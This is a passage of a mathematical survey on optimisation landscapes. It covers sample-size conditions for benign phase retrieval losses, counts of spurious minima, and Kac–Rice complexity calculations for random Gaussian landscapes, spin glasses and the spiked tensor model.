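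The two-variable matrix example shows the same thing analytically. Adding a slope $s\,x_1$ to that function changes its gradient by $s$ everywhere but does not change its Hessian. The saddles at $(0,\pm1)$ move to $(s,\pm\sqrt{1-s^2})$. At $s = 0.1$ there are still five stationary points with the same indices. At $s = 1$ the two saddles merge with the higher minimum at $(1,0)$, where one Hessian eigenvalue is zero, and for larger $s$ that minimum becomes a saddle. The Morse condition excludes such collisions by keeping the eigenvalues away from zero.

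### The price of uniformity

How many samples does this take? At a fixed θ, the error of the empirical gradient in a fixed direction is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and it exceeds a small t with probability of roughly $e^{-nt^2}$, up to constants in the exponent. To control all θ at once, one checks a fine grid and argues that little changes between neighbouring grid points. The gradient of a single sample can vary at a rate that grows like a power of d, so the spacing must shrink like a power of 1/d. A grid that fine has about $e^{c\,d\log d}$ points in d dimensions. The chance of a large error anywhere is then small only if $nt^2$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log d$, so the uniform error is about

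$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{d\log d}{n}}.$$

This is why the theorem of Mei and colleagues, which guarantees the correspondence with high probability, assumes a sample size of n ≥ C d log d. The constant C depends on ε, η, the size of the region and the tails of the data, but not on d. The theorem also assumes that each sample's contribution to the gradient has tails no heavier than Gaussian, and its contribution to the Hessian has tails no heavier than exponential.

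Montanari and Saeed point out that earlier general results of this kind all needed n ≥ C d log d. Their theorem on rate trivialisation avoids the logarithmic factor, but its conclusion is weaker, and it requires the loss to have a bounded second derivative, which excludes the quartic loss of phase retrieval.

### Phase retrieval violates the assumptions

In phase retrieval the labels are $y_i=(\theta^*\cdot x_i)^2$, with |θ*| = 1. Writing $z_i=\theta\cdot x_i$, the quartic loss and its Hessian are

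$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(z_i^2-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla^2\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(12z_i^2-4y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

The population risk has zero curvature along its sphere of saddles, which violates the Morse condition. Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which requires only that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue be at least η in absolute value wherever the gradient is small. If this eigenvalue is positive, all the eigenvalues are positive and remain so after a small change to the Hessian. If it is at most −η, it stays negative after a change of η/2, even if the zero eigenvalues change sign. The minima of the two risks then correspond one-to-one, and every other stationary point of the empirical risk is a strict saddle, though the number of saddles can change.

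For the quartic population risk divided by two, they divide the space into four regions:

| Region | Bound |
|---|---|
| Within 1/2 of the origin | Smallest eigenvalue at most −1.5 |
| Within 1/5 of the sphere of saddles | Smallest eigenvalue at most −0.78 |
| Within 1/10 of θ* or −θ* | Smallest eigenvalue at least 0.22 |
| Everywhere else | Gradient longer than 0.396 |

The argument therefore tolerates a gradient error of about 0.2 and a Hessian error of 0.11. These margins are generous, but on the order of d log d samples are too few to keep the Hessian error within its margin uniformly in θ. If θ is the unit vector along the first input $x_1$, then $z_1^2=|x_1|^2\approx d$, and this one sample contributes about $12d^2/n$ to the curvature along $x_1$. Uniform closeness therefore requires n to be much larger than d², which for d = 1,000 means well over a million samples. McRae makes the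 equivalent observation that, for phase retrieval, the restricted isometry property (a two-sided condition common in the theory of low-rank matrix recovery) requires at least order d² measurements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sample size in their phase retrieval result could be improved.

The error that $x_1$ causes is harmless, however, because it makes the loss larger and steeper where there is no solution. A proof that uses only lower bounds on the loss can ignore this error and needs far fewer samples. Sun, Qu and Wright proved that the landscape is benign with n of order d log³ d. Jian-Feng Cai, Meng Huang, Dong Li and Yang Wang then reduced this to d log d, and McRae recovers their bound.

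### A cap and a floor on the loss

A short derivation gives McRae's condition and shows exactly where the remaining logarithm enters. Let $r_i=z_i^2-y_i$ be the error on sample i, and let θ be a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature. Let u be the part of the signal θ* that is orthogonal to θ. Up to a factor of 4, the curvature along u is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(r_i+2z_i^2)(u\cdot x_i)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(3r_i+2y_i)(u\cdot x_i)^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

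The zero gradient means that $\sum_i r_iz_ix_i=0$. Since u is θ* minus a multiple of θ, this removes every term containing θ, and $\sum_i r_i(u\cdot x_i)^2$ reduces to $\sum_i r_iy_i$. It also gives $\sum_i r_iz_i^2=0$, so $\sum_i r_iy_i=-\sum_i r_i^2$. The inequality becomes

$$3\hat R(\theta)\ \le\ 2\,u^\top Mu\ \le\ 2L\,|u|^2,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where L is the largest eigenvalue of M. The two local tests thus put a cap of $\tfrac23L|u|^2$ on the loss at any local minimum.

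With unlimited data, L is 3, so the upper bound on the loss is 2|u|². The quartic population risk is at least $\tfrac83|u|^2$ at every θ, so both bounds can hold only if u = 0. The upper bound is then zero, so the loss is zero and θ = ±θ*. The argument does not need to treat any region of the landscape separately, and it uses curvature in only one direction, the part of the signal that θ misses.

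In a finite sample the floor drops slightly, but a uniform lower bound on the loss is available with n of order d. The cap is less robust. Keeping it below $\tfrac83|u|^2$ requires L < 4, even if the floor does not drop at all. Let $x_1$ now be the input with the largest label. Among n squared standard normal variables the largest is close to 2 log n, so along $x_1$ the matrix M has a quadratic form of at least

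$$\frac{y_1|x_1|^2}{n}\approx\frac{2d\log n}{n}.$$

If n is a fixed multiple of d, this grows slowly but without limit as d increases. With d = 10,000 and four samples per parameter, the largest of the 40,000 labels is about 18, which puts L above 4.4 and already violates the condition. For the condition to hold, n must be at least of order d log d, and McRae notes that this cannot be improved.

That limit comes from the proof and does not show that bad minima exist below $d \log d$. The sharper upper bound involves $u^\top Mu$, which is close to its population value for most directions $u$. At a spurious minimum, either the missing part of the signal would have to align with the few inputs that have exceptionally large labels, or the lower bound would have to have fallen.

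### Between d and d log d

Large labels change the landscape near the signal, where many proofs rely on local convexity. The weight of a sample in the Hessian is $12z_i^2-4y_i$, which is strongly negative if the label is large but the current fit $z_i$ is small. At θ* itself, all weights are positive because $z_i^2=y_i$. If θ is a fixed distance r from θ*, displaced at right angles to θ*, then typically one of the n Gaussian inputs has a component along the displacement that brings $z_i$ close to zero, while its label is still about $2r^2\log n$ for small r. This sample contributes roughly $-8r^2(d/n)\log n$ to the curvature along its own direction, and the other samples contribute about 8. The total is negative if n is small compared with d log d.

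*The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples*, by Liu and co-authors, proves that this is the general situation. When n is much smaller than d log d, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at almost every fixed point in a ball around the signal. If n is much larger than d, the negative gradient still has a positive component towards θ* throughout a shell that excludes only a small neighbourhood of the signal, so gradient descent from within the shell gets close to θ*. At a distance of about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, this gradient property also fails when n is much smaller than d log d. Neither the negative eigenvalues nor the failure of the gradient property amounts to a spurious minimum, since a point with negative curvature is not a minimum.

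As of 2026, it was still unresolved whether the quartic loss is benign with n of order d. McRae (April 2026 version) sees some evidence that it can be, though no rigorous proof, but Cai, Jin and colleagues write in *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) that the landscape "seems unfavorable" at this sample size. The known upper bound remains d log d. Statistical physics calculations give thresholds at constant α, but they rest on assumptions that have yet to be rigorously justified.

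### Removing the logarithm by changing the loss

Since large labels cause the trouble, one remedy is to reduce their influence. If each squared error is divided by $1+y_i$, for instance, the weights in the Hessian become

$$\frac{12z_i^2-4y_i}{1+y_i}\ \ge\ -4,$$

so no single sample can contribute more than about 4d/n of negative curvature, and the logarithm is gone. This choice is only the simplest illustration. Cai, Huang, Li and Wang studied several losses of this type, which they call quotient intensity models, with denominators that combine the label with other terms such as |θ|². They also proposed perturbed amplitude models, which compare the square roots of $z_i^2$ and $y_i$ after adding a multiple of |θ|² to both. The square root tames the large labels, and the added term removes the kink that |z| would otherwise have at zero. For real Gaussian inputs they proved that both kinds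 of loss are benign with high probability once n ≥ Cd.

That is the best possible order, because a signal with d unknown coordinates cannot be recovered from fewer than about d measurements. The result also shows that the recovery problem itself does not require the logarithm. Proving benignity can require different sample sizes for two losses that have the same global minima and are evaluated on the same data.

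### Removing it by adding columns

The quartic loss can stay as it is if the search space grows, as in the formulation of McRae with a matrix X of p columns in place of the vector θ. The derivation of the cap carries over, with u now the part of the signal orthogonal to all the columns. The difference is that one can move any of the p columns along u, and at a local minimum each of these moves must have non-negative curvature. Adding up the p inequalities gives

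$$(p+2)\,\hat R(X)\ \le\ 2L\,|u|^2.$$

The cap now falls as p grows. If the loss is at least $a\,\|XX^\top-\theta^*\theta^{*\top}\|^2$ for some positive a, it is also at least a|u|², because $XX^\top$ cannot reproduce a part of the signal that its columns miss. All local minima are therefore global if

$$(p+2)\,a>2L.$$

With n of order d, the largest eigenvalue L can be of order log d, so a number of columns of order log d is enough, provided that a doesn't shrink as p increases. (McRae's version for small p has a slightly larger left-hand side, which is what makes p = 1 work with unlimited data.)

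Keeping a constant is the harder part. It can fail for general matrix recovery. McRae cites a counterexample by Richard Zhang in which too many columns bring back spurious minima far from the truth. In phase retrieval, positivity prevents this. The error $XX^\top-\theta^*\theta^{*\top}$ splits into a low-rank matrix and a matrix H with no negative eigenvalues. The measurements $x_i^\top Hx_i$ are therefore never negative, so they cannot cancel each other. When n is of order d, their average is at least a constant times the trace of H, whatever the rank of H. The same idea underlies the guarantees for PhaseLift, a convex method that optimises over all d × d matrices without negative eigenvalues. McRae's formulation achieves the same order of sample size with dp unknowns instead of order d². Under suitable conditions, it also extends to non-Gaussian inputs with similarly light tails.

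In simulations, the optimiser needed far fewer columns than the theory might suggest. McRae ran it from random starting points on 100 random problems per setting, with d = 50 and few measurements per parameter. With three columns it recovered the signal every time, for both real and complex data, but with one or two it failed on some of the same problems.

A constant number of columns is enough for the amplitude loss, which compares |z| with |θ*·x|. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to McRae's 2025 paper, which leaves open whether the single-column version has spurious minima.

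### Measurements from a diffraction experiment

Independent Gaussian inputs are a convenient model, but optical instruments do not produce them. In coded diffraction, light from an object passes through a mask, which multiplies each coordinate of the signal by a random number. A detector then records the intensity of the diffraction pattern, which is the squared magnitude of the masked signal's Fourier transform. Each mask yields d measurements that all depend on the same d random numbers, so arguments that treat the measurements as independent do not apply.

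Cai and colleagues prove what is, to their knowledge, the first global guarantee of a benign landscape for this model. For a fixed signal and noiseless data, order log d masks suffice, or order d log d measurements in total. An admissible mask blocks each coordinate with probability one half and otherwise multiplies it by √2 times 1, −1, i or −i.

The number of columns p in their theorem is of order log⁵ d because of the condition (p + 2)a > 2L. Their lower bound on the loss holds with a of order 1/log⁴ d instead of a constant, and the largest eigenvalue L is at most of order log d, so 2L/a is at most of order log⁵ d.

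This is asymptotically tiny compared with d, and the paper describes it as mild, but it is large at realistic sizes. For an image with a million pixels, log⁵(2d) is about 640,000, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The matrix X would then be nearly as large as the full d × d matrix that the factorisation was meant to avoid. The theorem shows that the obstacle is at most polylogarithmic, but it does not provide a usable way to choose p.

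### A loss with kinks

All of these results concern smooth losses or formulations that add columns. One might also want a loss that grows more slowly with the error, so that a few corrupted labels do less damage. A natural candidate is

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|(\theta\cdot x_i)^2-(\theta^*\cdot x_i)^2\big|,$$

whose population version is benign. Wang and colleagues prove that the empirical version is not. For every fixed dimension d ≥ 4, the probability that it has a sharp spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as n tends to infinity. "Sharp" means that the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum, as at the bottom of a V.

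Their one-dimensional example, $H_n(t)=-t^2+a|t|$, shows the mechanism. When the sample average a is positive, which happens half the time, the origin is a local minimum between two maxima at t = ±a/2 of height a²/4. The standard deviation of a is $1/\sqrt n$. With n = 10,000 and a = 0.01, the valley extends 0.005 to either side and is 0.000025 deep. More data make the valley narrower and shallower but don't make it less likely to appear.

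On any bounded interval, $H_n$ converges uniformly to −t². Its slope, wherever it exists, also converges uniformly, because it differs from −2t by at most |a|. The premise that the Hessians are close fails at zero, where the slope jumps from −a to a and the second derivative does not exist. No bound on the curvature can therefore stop a downward-curving function from acquiring a minimum there.

Replacing |t| with $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, for a fixed positive s, rounds off the kink and restores the premise. The second derivative at zero is then −2 + a/s, so the valley exists only if a > 2s. With s = 0.1 and n = 400, this is a four-standard-deviation event with a probability of about 0.00003, and it becomes rarer as n grows. Smoothing also works in phase retrieval. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the absolute-value loss has a benign empirical landscape when smoothed by a small, fixed amount.

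### Counting the sharp minima

In d dimensions, a single kink blocks movement in only one direction. A sharp minimum needs d kinks to meet at a point, which means that θ fits d of the samples exactly, each up to sign:

$$\theta\cdot x_i=\pm\,\theta^*\cdot x_i\qquad\text{for } d\text{ values of }i.$$

Each choice of d samples and signs determines one candidate θ. If all signs agree, the candidate is θ* or −θ*. Otherwise the candidate is wrong, and it is a sharp minimum if the slope from the remaining n − d samples is weak enough for the kinks from the d chosen samples to outweigh it.

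The proof looks for such candidates near the population saddles, where the slope is weakest. There are of order $n^d$ ways to choose the samples. A candidate falls within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the sphere of saddles with probability of order 1/n, because this restricts two quantities: its component along θ* and the length of the rest. There the slope from the remaining samples is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each of d directions, while the kinks can withstand only a slope of order 1/n. The probability that the slope is small enough in every direction is of order $n^{-d/2}$. The expected number of sharp minima is therefore at least of order

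$$n^d\cdot\frac1n\cdot n^{-d/2}=n^{d/2-1}.$$

At d = 4, the expected number of spurious minima grows in proportion to the sample size n, even though the empirical risk converges to a function that has none.

As with annealed complexity, a large expected number alone proves little about a typical sample. Wang and colleagues close the gap with the second moment. For a count N that is never negative, the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives

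$$\mathbb P(N>0)\ \ge\ \frac{(\mathbb E N)^2}{\mathbb E N^2}.$$

They show that, for the minima near the saddles, the right-hand side tends to a limit above 0.136 in every dimension. The last step uses computer-certified numerical bounds. The idea of counting within a shrinking tube around the saddles came from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol in 2026, after the human authors had had only a conjecture for years.

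The bound is conservative. In tests with d = 4 and 100 random datasets at each of six sample sizes n from 12 to 64, more than half of the datasets had a sharp spurious minimum, and the fraction hardly changed with n. The theorem keeps d fixed while n grows, so it gives no threshold in the sample ratio α and does not cover the regime where n and d grow together.

An algorithm may not find these minima even when they exist. For n ≥ 2d, every stationary point of the absolute-value loss is, with probability one, either a strict local minimum or a saddle that suitable noisy subgradient methods escape. Only the spurious minima could therefore trap these methods. To test how often they do, Wang and colleagues ran such a method with d = 100 from starting points near directions orthogonal to the signal. The frequency of recovery rose sharply at around four samples per parameter and depended little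 on how far the start was perturbed.

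## Counting the minima of a Gaussian random landscape

Comparing the empirical risk with the population risk works when there is enough data for the noise to average out. With less data, one can count the stationary points directly. This calculation is simplest for a Gaussian random function, whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A training loss is a sum over data, so it is usually not Gaussian, but the same counting formula applies to it.

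### The Kac–Rice formula

Take a smooth function f on the line whose derivative vanishes only at isolated points, with f″ ≠ 0 there. Near such a point f′ is almost a straight line of slope f″, so |f′| stays below a small ε on an interval of length about 2ε/|f″|. Integrating |f″|/(2ε) over that interval gives 1. The number of stationary points is therefore the integral of |f″|/(2ε) over all x where |f′(x)| < ε, in the limit of small ε. If f is random, averaging turns the condition on f′ into a probability density:

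$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal N=\int p_{f'(x)}(0)\;\mathbb E\big[\,|f''(x)|\;\big|\;f'(x)=0\,\big]\,dx.$$

Here $p_{f'(x)}(0)$ is the density of f′(x) at zero. Mark Kac introduced this kind of formula in 1943 to count the real roots of random polynomials, and Stephen Rice developed it for random functions. The asymptotic expression quoted in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) gives an average of only about 3.6 real roots for a polynomial of degree 100 with independent standard normal coefficients.

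In d dimensions the gradient replaces f′. Near a stationary point, the map from x to the gradient stretches volumes by the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant, so this determinant replaces |f″|:

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal N=\int p_{\nabla E(x)}(0)\;\mathbb E\big[\,|\det\nabla^2E(x)|\;\big|\;\nabla E(x)=0\,\big]\,dx.$$

To count only minima, one multiplies the determinant by an indicator that equals 1 if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue and 0 otherwise. Other indicators can restrict the count to points with a given height or a given overlap with a signal. The formula assumes that stationary points are isolated, so it does not apply directly to continuous families of them, such as the rotated copies of a quadratic network.

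A one-dimensional example shows what the absolute value and the indicator do. Let $E(x)=\mu x^2/2+V(x)$, where V is a Gaussian function with mean zero whose statistics are the same everywhere on the line. The variance of V′ is then constant, so its derivative, $2\,\mathbb E[V'V'']$, is zero. Uncorrelated normal variables are independent, and the condition on the gradient therefore has no effect on V″. The density of E′(x) at zero is the density of V′ at −μx, which integrates to 1/μ over all x. This leaves

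$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal N=\mathbb E\,\big|1+V''/\mu\big|.$$

If V″ has standard deviation μ, the mean number of stationary points is 1.17, made up of 1.08 minima and 0.08 maxima. Without the absolute value the answer would be 1 for any V, because a function that rises at both ends always has one more minimum than maxima. In higher dimensions the signed count, which is the number of stationary points of even index minus the number of odd index, is also fixed by topology, so it doesn't measure how rugged the landscape is.

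The formula gives an average, so the earlier caution about annealed counts applies. If the mean number of minima tends to zero, typical landscapes have none, but a large mean does not imply that typical landscapes have any.

### A random function in a bowl

The standard example in d dimensions is

$$E(x)=\tfrac{\mu}{2}|x|^2+V(x),\qquad \mathbb E[V(x)V(y)]=d\,f\!\left(\frac{|x-y|^2}{2d}\right),$$

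where V is Gaussian with mean zero and f is a smooth function that decays at large distances. The bowl has curvature μ. The natural unit for the random curvatures is $\mu_c=\sqrt{f''(0)}$, so the only parameter that matters for the count is $m=\mu/\mu_c$.

As on the line, the gradient and the Hessian of V at the same point are independent. The gradient density now integrates to $\mu^{-d}$, so the mean count is $\mu^{-d}\,\mathbb E|\det(\mu I+\nabla^2V)|$. Differentiating the covariance four times gives the statistics of the Hessian of V. Its off-diagonal entries have variance $\mu_c^2/d$ and its diagonal entries have variance $3\mu_c^2/d$, with a covariance of $\mu_c^2/d$ between any two diagonal entries. A matrix with these statistics has the form

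$$\nabla^2V=\mu_c\,(G+tI).$$

The entries of the symmetric matrix G are independent normal variables, with variance 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it. This is the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble, or GOE, of random matrix theory. For large d its eigenvalues fill the interval [−2, 2] with the semicircle density $\sqrt{4-\lambda^2}/(2\pi)$. The number t is a separate normal variable of variance 1/d, which raises or lowers all the curvatures together. The mean number of stationary points becomes

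$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal N=m^{-d}\;\mathbb E\,\big|\det\big((m+t)I+G\big)\big|.$$

At a fixed location t is small, about 0.1 in size for d = 100. It matters because the determinant changes exponentially with d. Write s = m + t for the total shift of the spectrum. A given s has probability density of about $e^{-d(s-m)^2/2}$, and for |s| ≤ 2 the semicircle density gives

$$\frac1d\log\mathbb E\,|\det(sI+G)|\;\to\;\frac{s^2}{4}-\frac12 .$$

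The growth rate of the mean count is therefore the maximum over s of

$$-\ln m-\frac{(s-m)^2}{2}+\frac{s^2}{4}-\frac12 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 2m. For m < 1 this lies within the range where the formula for the determinant holds, and the result is

$$\Sigma_{\rm total}=\frac{m^2-1}{2}-\ln m .$$

So the stationary points that dominate the average have t = m, although such a shift is exponentially unlikely at a location chosen in advance. Their scaled Hessian spectrum runs from 2m − 2 to 2m + 2, which includes negative values. At m = 0.5, about 20% of the curvatures are negative, so these points are saddles. *Glass-like transition described by toppling of stability hierarchy* (Grela and Khoruzhenko, 2021) obtains the same fraction from the average number of stationary points of each index.

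### Requiring positive curvature

At a minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. When m is small, this requires either a large shift t or an unusual matrix G whose lowest eigenvalues lie well above −2. The second is much less likely because it requires moving a positive fraction of the d eigenvalues, which has a probability of order $e^{-cd^2}$, compared with $e^{-cd}$ for a large shift. To leading order, the constraint is therefore s ≥ 2.

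For m < 1 the exponent decreases as s grows beyond 2, so the maximum is at s = 2 exactly. Substituting this value gives

$$\Sigma_{\rm min}=-\frac32+2m-\frac{m^2}{2}-\ln m=\Sigma_{\rm total}-(1-m)^2 .$$

The bulk of the Hessian spectrum at these minima starts at zero, so the typical minimum is barely a minimum.

The formulas agree with those of Fyodorov and Nadal, Fyodorov, and Grela and Khoruzhenko. (Fyodorov's notes print m as μ/f″(0), without the square root, and Pacco's version of the total complexity has the step function reversed.) At m = 0.5 and d = 100 they give the following counts:

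| | All stationary points | Minima |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate Σ | 0.318 | 0.068 |
| $e^{100\,\Sigma}$ | 7 × 10¹³ | 910 |
| Estimate with lower-order factors | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 270,000 |

The last row is a warning against reading a complexity as a count. For all stationary points, the missing factor is $4\sqrt{d(1-m^2)/\pi}$, or about 20. For minima, the exponent in Fyodorov and Nadal's expansion has a second term,

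$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{3}(1-m)^{3/2}\sqrt d ,$$

which equals 6.7 here, almost as much as the leading term of 6.8. It arises because the condition s ≥ 2 is not quite a hard limit. Squeezing the edge of the spectrum of G inwards by a small ε costs $d^2\varepsilon^3/24$ in the exponent, but it allows a smaller shift, which gains $d(1-m)\varepsilon$. The best compromise is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{8(1-m)/d}$, or 0.2 in this example. Further terms in the expansion bring the estimate to 270,000.

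### One threshold for both counts

Requiring the Hessian to be positive definite greatly reduces the count, but the complexity of minima, like the total complexity, is positive for every m < 1 and zero at m = 1. Just below m = 1, the total complexity is about (1 − m)² and the complexity of minima is about (1 − m)³/3. Both vanish at the same m because the dominant shift, 2m, reaches 2 at m = 1, so the dominant stationary points stop being saddles at the value of m where their number stops growing exponentially.

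For m > 1 the determinant formula for s > 2 applies, and the maximum moves to s = m + 1/m. The complexity there is zero, and the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum at the dominant point, in the original units, is

$$\mu_c\left(m+\frac1m-2\right)=\frac{(\mu-\mu_c)^2}{\mu}.$$

The landscape thus has positive curvature at its minimum throughout the simple phase, but the minimum becomes very flat as μ approaches μ_c. At μ = 1.1μ_c, its smallest curvature is less than 1% of the bowl's.

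Not only the mean number of minima but also the mean number of all stationary points tends to 1 for fixed m > 1. Since the function always has a minimum, typical landscapes have no other stationary point. The two counts approach this limit on different scales. The mean total changes from exponential growth to a bounded number in two steps, with m − 1 of order $d^{-1/2}$ and then $d^{-1/3}$, and at m = 1 it grows like $d^{1/4}$. The mean number of minima has only the second scale. If $m=1+\delta d^{-1/3}$, Fyodorov shows that it tends to

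$$2\,\mathbb E\big[\exp(\delta Z-\delta^3/3)\big],$$

where the random variable Z has the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix. At δ = 0 the expectation is 1, so a landscape exactly at the threshold has two minima on average.

Grela and Khoruzhenko follow the other stationary points through the transition. Slightly above m = 1, minima are the most common kind on average, followed by saddles of index one, index two and so on. Below m = 1, the most common index becomes positive, which they call the toppling of the stability hierarchy. Their probabilities are ratios of average counts, so they need not describe a point picked from a typical landscape.

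Confining a landscape in a bowl does not always produce such a transition. Pacco cites a landscape made of random plane waves whose average complexity falls quickly as the bowl's curvature increases but stays positive at every finite curvature.

### Spin glasses on a sphere

On a sphere, the curvature of the surface plays the role of the bowl. In the two-spin model, whose energy is a quadratic plus a random field, the mean number of stationary points falls from 2d to 2 as the field grows. Mehta and colleagues show that, with probability one, the stationarity equations have exactly 2d complex solutions at every field strength, corresponding to the eigenvalues of a 2d × 2d matrix. Without a field, all the solutions are real. As the field grows, pairs of them merge and become non-real, so they no longer represent points on the sphere.

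The mean number of minima falls from two to one in the same model. Fyodorov and Le Doussal find that the higher minimum has an appreciable chance of becoming a saddle only when the field components reach order $d^{-1/6}$. The function just given for the bowl also describes this change, with δ = 0 corresponding to the zero-field model.

The p-spin model replaces the quadratic energy by a random polynomial of degree p. Mixed models add several such polynomials together. On the unit sphere, the covariance of the energy at two points depends only on their inner product u and can be written as dξ(u). For a pure model ξ(u) is proportional to $u^p$, and a field with random normal components adds a linear term. Let ξ′ and ξ″ stand for the derivatives at u = 1. They set the variances of the gradient and of the Hessian entries, and Fyodorov's formulas reduce to

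$$\Sigma_{\rm total}=\frac12\ln\frac{\xi''}{\xi'},\qquad \Sigma_{\rm min}=\frac12\ln\frac{\xi''}{\xi'}-\frac{\xi''-\xi'}{\xi''+\xi'}$$

when ξ″ > ξ′. For the pure three-spin model without a field, ξ″/ξ′ is 2, and the rates are 0.347 and 0.013. In 1,000 dimensions that is a factor of about $e^{347}$ for all stationary points but only $e^{13}$, or half a million, for minima. Again both rates vanish together, at ξ″ = ξ′. A random field raises ξ′ and leaves ξ″ unchanged, so a strong enough field removes the ruggedness.

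Belius, Černý and colleagues (2021), in *Triviality of the geometry of mixed p-spin spherical Hamiltonians with external field*, turned this into a theorem that also allows a fixed field of strength h. If

$$h^2>\xi''-\xi',$$

then with probability tending to 1 the energy has exactly one minimum, one maximum and no other stationary points. The proof shows that the mean number of stationary points tends to exactly 2, the fewest that a sphere allows, and Markov's inequality then rules out any more. This takes a finer calculation than showing that the complexity is zero.

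The theorem also gives the position of the optimum. Its overlap with the field direction is $h/\sqrt{\xi'+h^2}$. For the pure three-spin model this is 0.71 just above the threshold, so the optimum of a trivial landscape can lie 45° away from the direction that made the landscape trivial. The curvature closest to zero there is, suitably scaled,

$$\frac{\big(\sqrt{\xi'+h^2}-\sqrt{\xi''}\big)^2}{\sqrt{\xi'+h^2}},$$

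which has the same form as $(\mu-\mu_c)^2/\mu$ for the bowl and likewise vanishes at the threshold.

### When the average is too large

Below the threshold the mean count grows exponentially, and an explicit calculation shows the difference between average and typical landscapes. The example is the three-spin model with ξ(u) = u³ and a field of strength h = 1, which is either a fixed vector or a vector with random normal components of the same typical length. The rest of the energy has no preferred direction, and the length of a random vector barely fluctuates in high dimensions, so typical landscapes should be equally rugged in both versions.

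Their averages differ. The formula of Belius and colleagues for the fixed field gives a rate of $\frac12\ln2-\frac16=0.180$. The random field raises ξ′ from 3 to 4, which gives a rate of $\frac12\ln\frac64=0.203$. In 1,000 dimensions the exponential factors differ by a factor of about eight billion. The excess comes from exponentially rare draws in which the random field is 13% shorter than usual and so leaves many more stationary points.

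Even the smaller of these rates overstates the typical count, for which one needs the quenched complexity, based on the mean of $\log\mathcal N$. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, developed a version of the Kac–Rice formula for this. It counts sets of n stationary points in the same landscape, which gives $\mathbb E\,\mathcal N^n$ for whole numbers n, and then uses

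$$\log\mathcal N=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathcal N^n-1}{n}.$$

The replica method of statistical physics extends the result from whole numbers n to n near zero, but this step is not rigorous. For pure p-spin models in a fixed field, the method gives a quenched complexity that is positive below the threshold of Belius and colleagues but smaller than the annealed complexity. This supports their conjecture that the threshold is sharp. Without a field, the two complexities of the pure model are equal for p ≥ 3, and a rigorous second-moment calculation confirms the replica result in that case.

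### A signal competing with the noise

A field is the simplest kind of signal, because it tilts the landscape everywhere. In many estimation problems the signal has no slope near the equator, where almost all random starting points lie. Ros and colleagues study the energy

$$\text{(pure p-spin noise, p ≥ 3)}\;-\;r\,d\,\frac{q^k}{k},$$

where q is the overlap with the signal direction and r is the signal strength. At r = 0 there are exponentially many minima in a band around the equator. What happens to them as r grows depends on k:

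| Signal term | Effect at the equator | Minima near the equator |
|---|---|---|
| q | Slope towards the signal | The band moves towards the signal and vanishes at a finite r |
| q² | No slope, but negative curvature towards the signal | They vanish at a finite r |
| q³ or higher | Neither slope nor curvature | They remain at every finite r |

For k = 1, the final landscape has a single minimum. For k = 2, it has two, one on each side of the equator, and the mechanism is different. The signal has no slope at q = 0, so it does not remove the stationary points there, but it adds a rank-one term to their Hessians. Once r is large enough, this term moves one eigenvalue out of the bulk and below zero, and the former minima become saddles with a single descent direction, towards the signal. A rank-one term cannot change the exponential rate of a determinant, so the average number of stationary points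 near the equator grows at the same rate as without a signal. Requiring the Hessian to be positive definite therefore changes the threshold for k = 2. The change would not appear in a count of all stationary points, or in a count of minima based only on the bulk of the Hessian spectrum.

The case k ≥ 3 includes the spiked tensor model, a standard test problem for recovering structure from noisy data. A tensor of order k is an array with k indices, and the data are a rank-one tensor built from a hidden unit vector u, multiplied by a strength λ, plus Gaussian noise:

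$$Y=\lambda\,u^{\otimes k}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}\,W.$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate of u is the unit vector θ that minimises $E(\theta)=-\langle Y,\theta^{\otimes k}\rangle$. The average of this function over the noise is $-\lambda q^k$, whose gradient and Hessian both vanish on the equator, so the proofs that compare a sample with its population version do not apply. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, computed the mean number of stationary points and of minima at each overlap. Near the equator, for q ≥ 0, the rate for all stationary points is

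$$\frac12\ln(k-1)+\frac12\ln(1-q^2)-k\lambda^2q^{2k-2}(1-q^2)+\frac{k}{k-2}\lambda^2q^{2k}.$$

The first term is the rate without a signal. The second accounts for the sphere's smaller area at higher latitudes, and the third for the low probability that the noise cancels the signal's slope. For large λ, the third term ends the band at an overlap of order $\lambda^{-1/(k-1)}$.

Minima occupy a narrower band because of the Hessian. Relative to the noise, the signal contributes a rank-one term of strength

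$$\sqrt{2k(k-1)}\;\lambda\,q^{k-2}(1-q^2),$$

and an eigenvalue separates from the bulk when this exceeds 1. That happens at an overlap of order $\lambda^{-1/(k-2)}$, beyond which minima soon become exponentially rare. For k = 3 and λ = 100, the band of stationary points extends to q ≈ 0.058 on the signal's side of the equator, while the band of minima ends at about 0.004. The points in between are almost all saddles.

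Good minima appear at a much lower signal strength. For k = 3, according to the average count, stationary points well aligned with u first appear at λ ≈ 0.82. Their overlap with u is 0.71 there and rises to 0.99 at λ = 3. At first these points have a higher loss than the best minima near the equator, so the global minimum is still uninformative. Above a second constant value of λ, the informative minimum becomes global, but the minima near the equator remain far more numerous.

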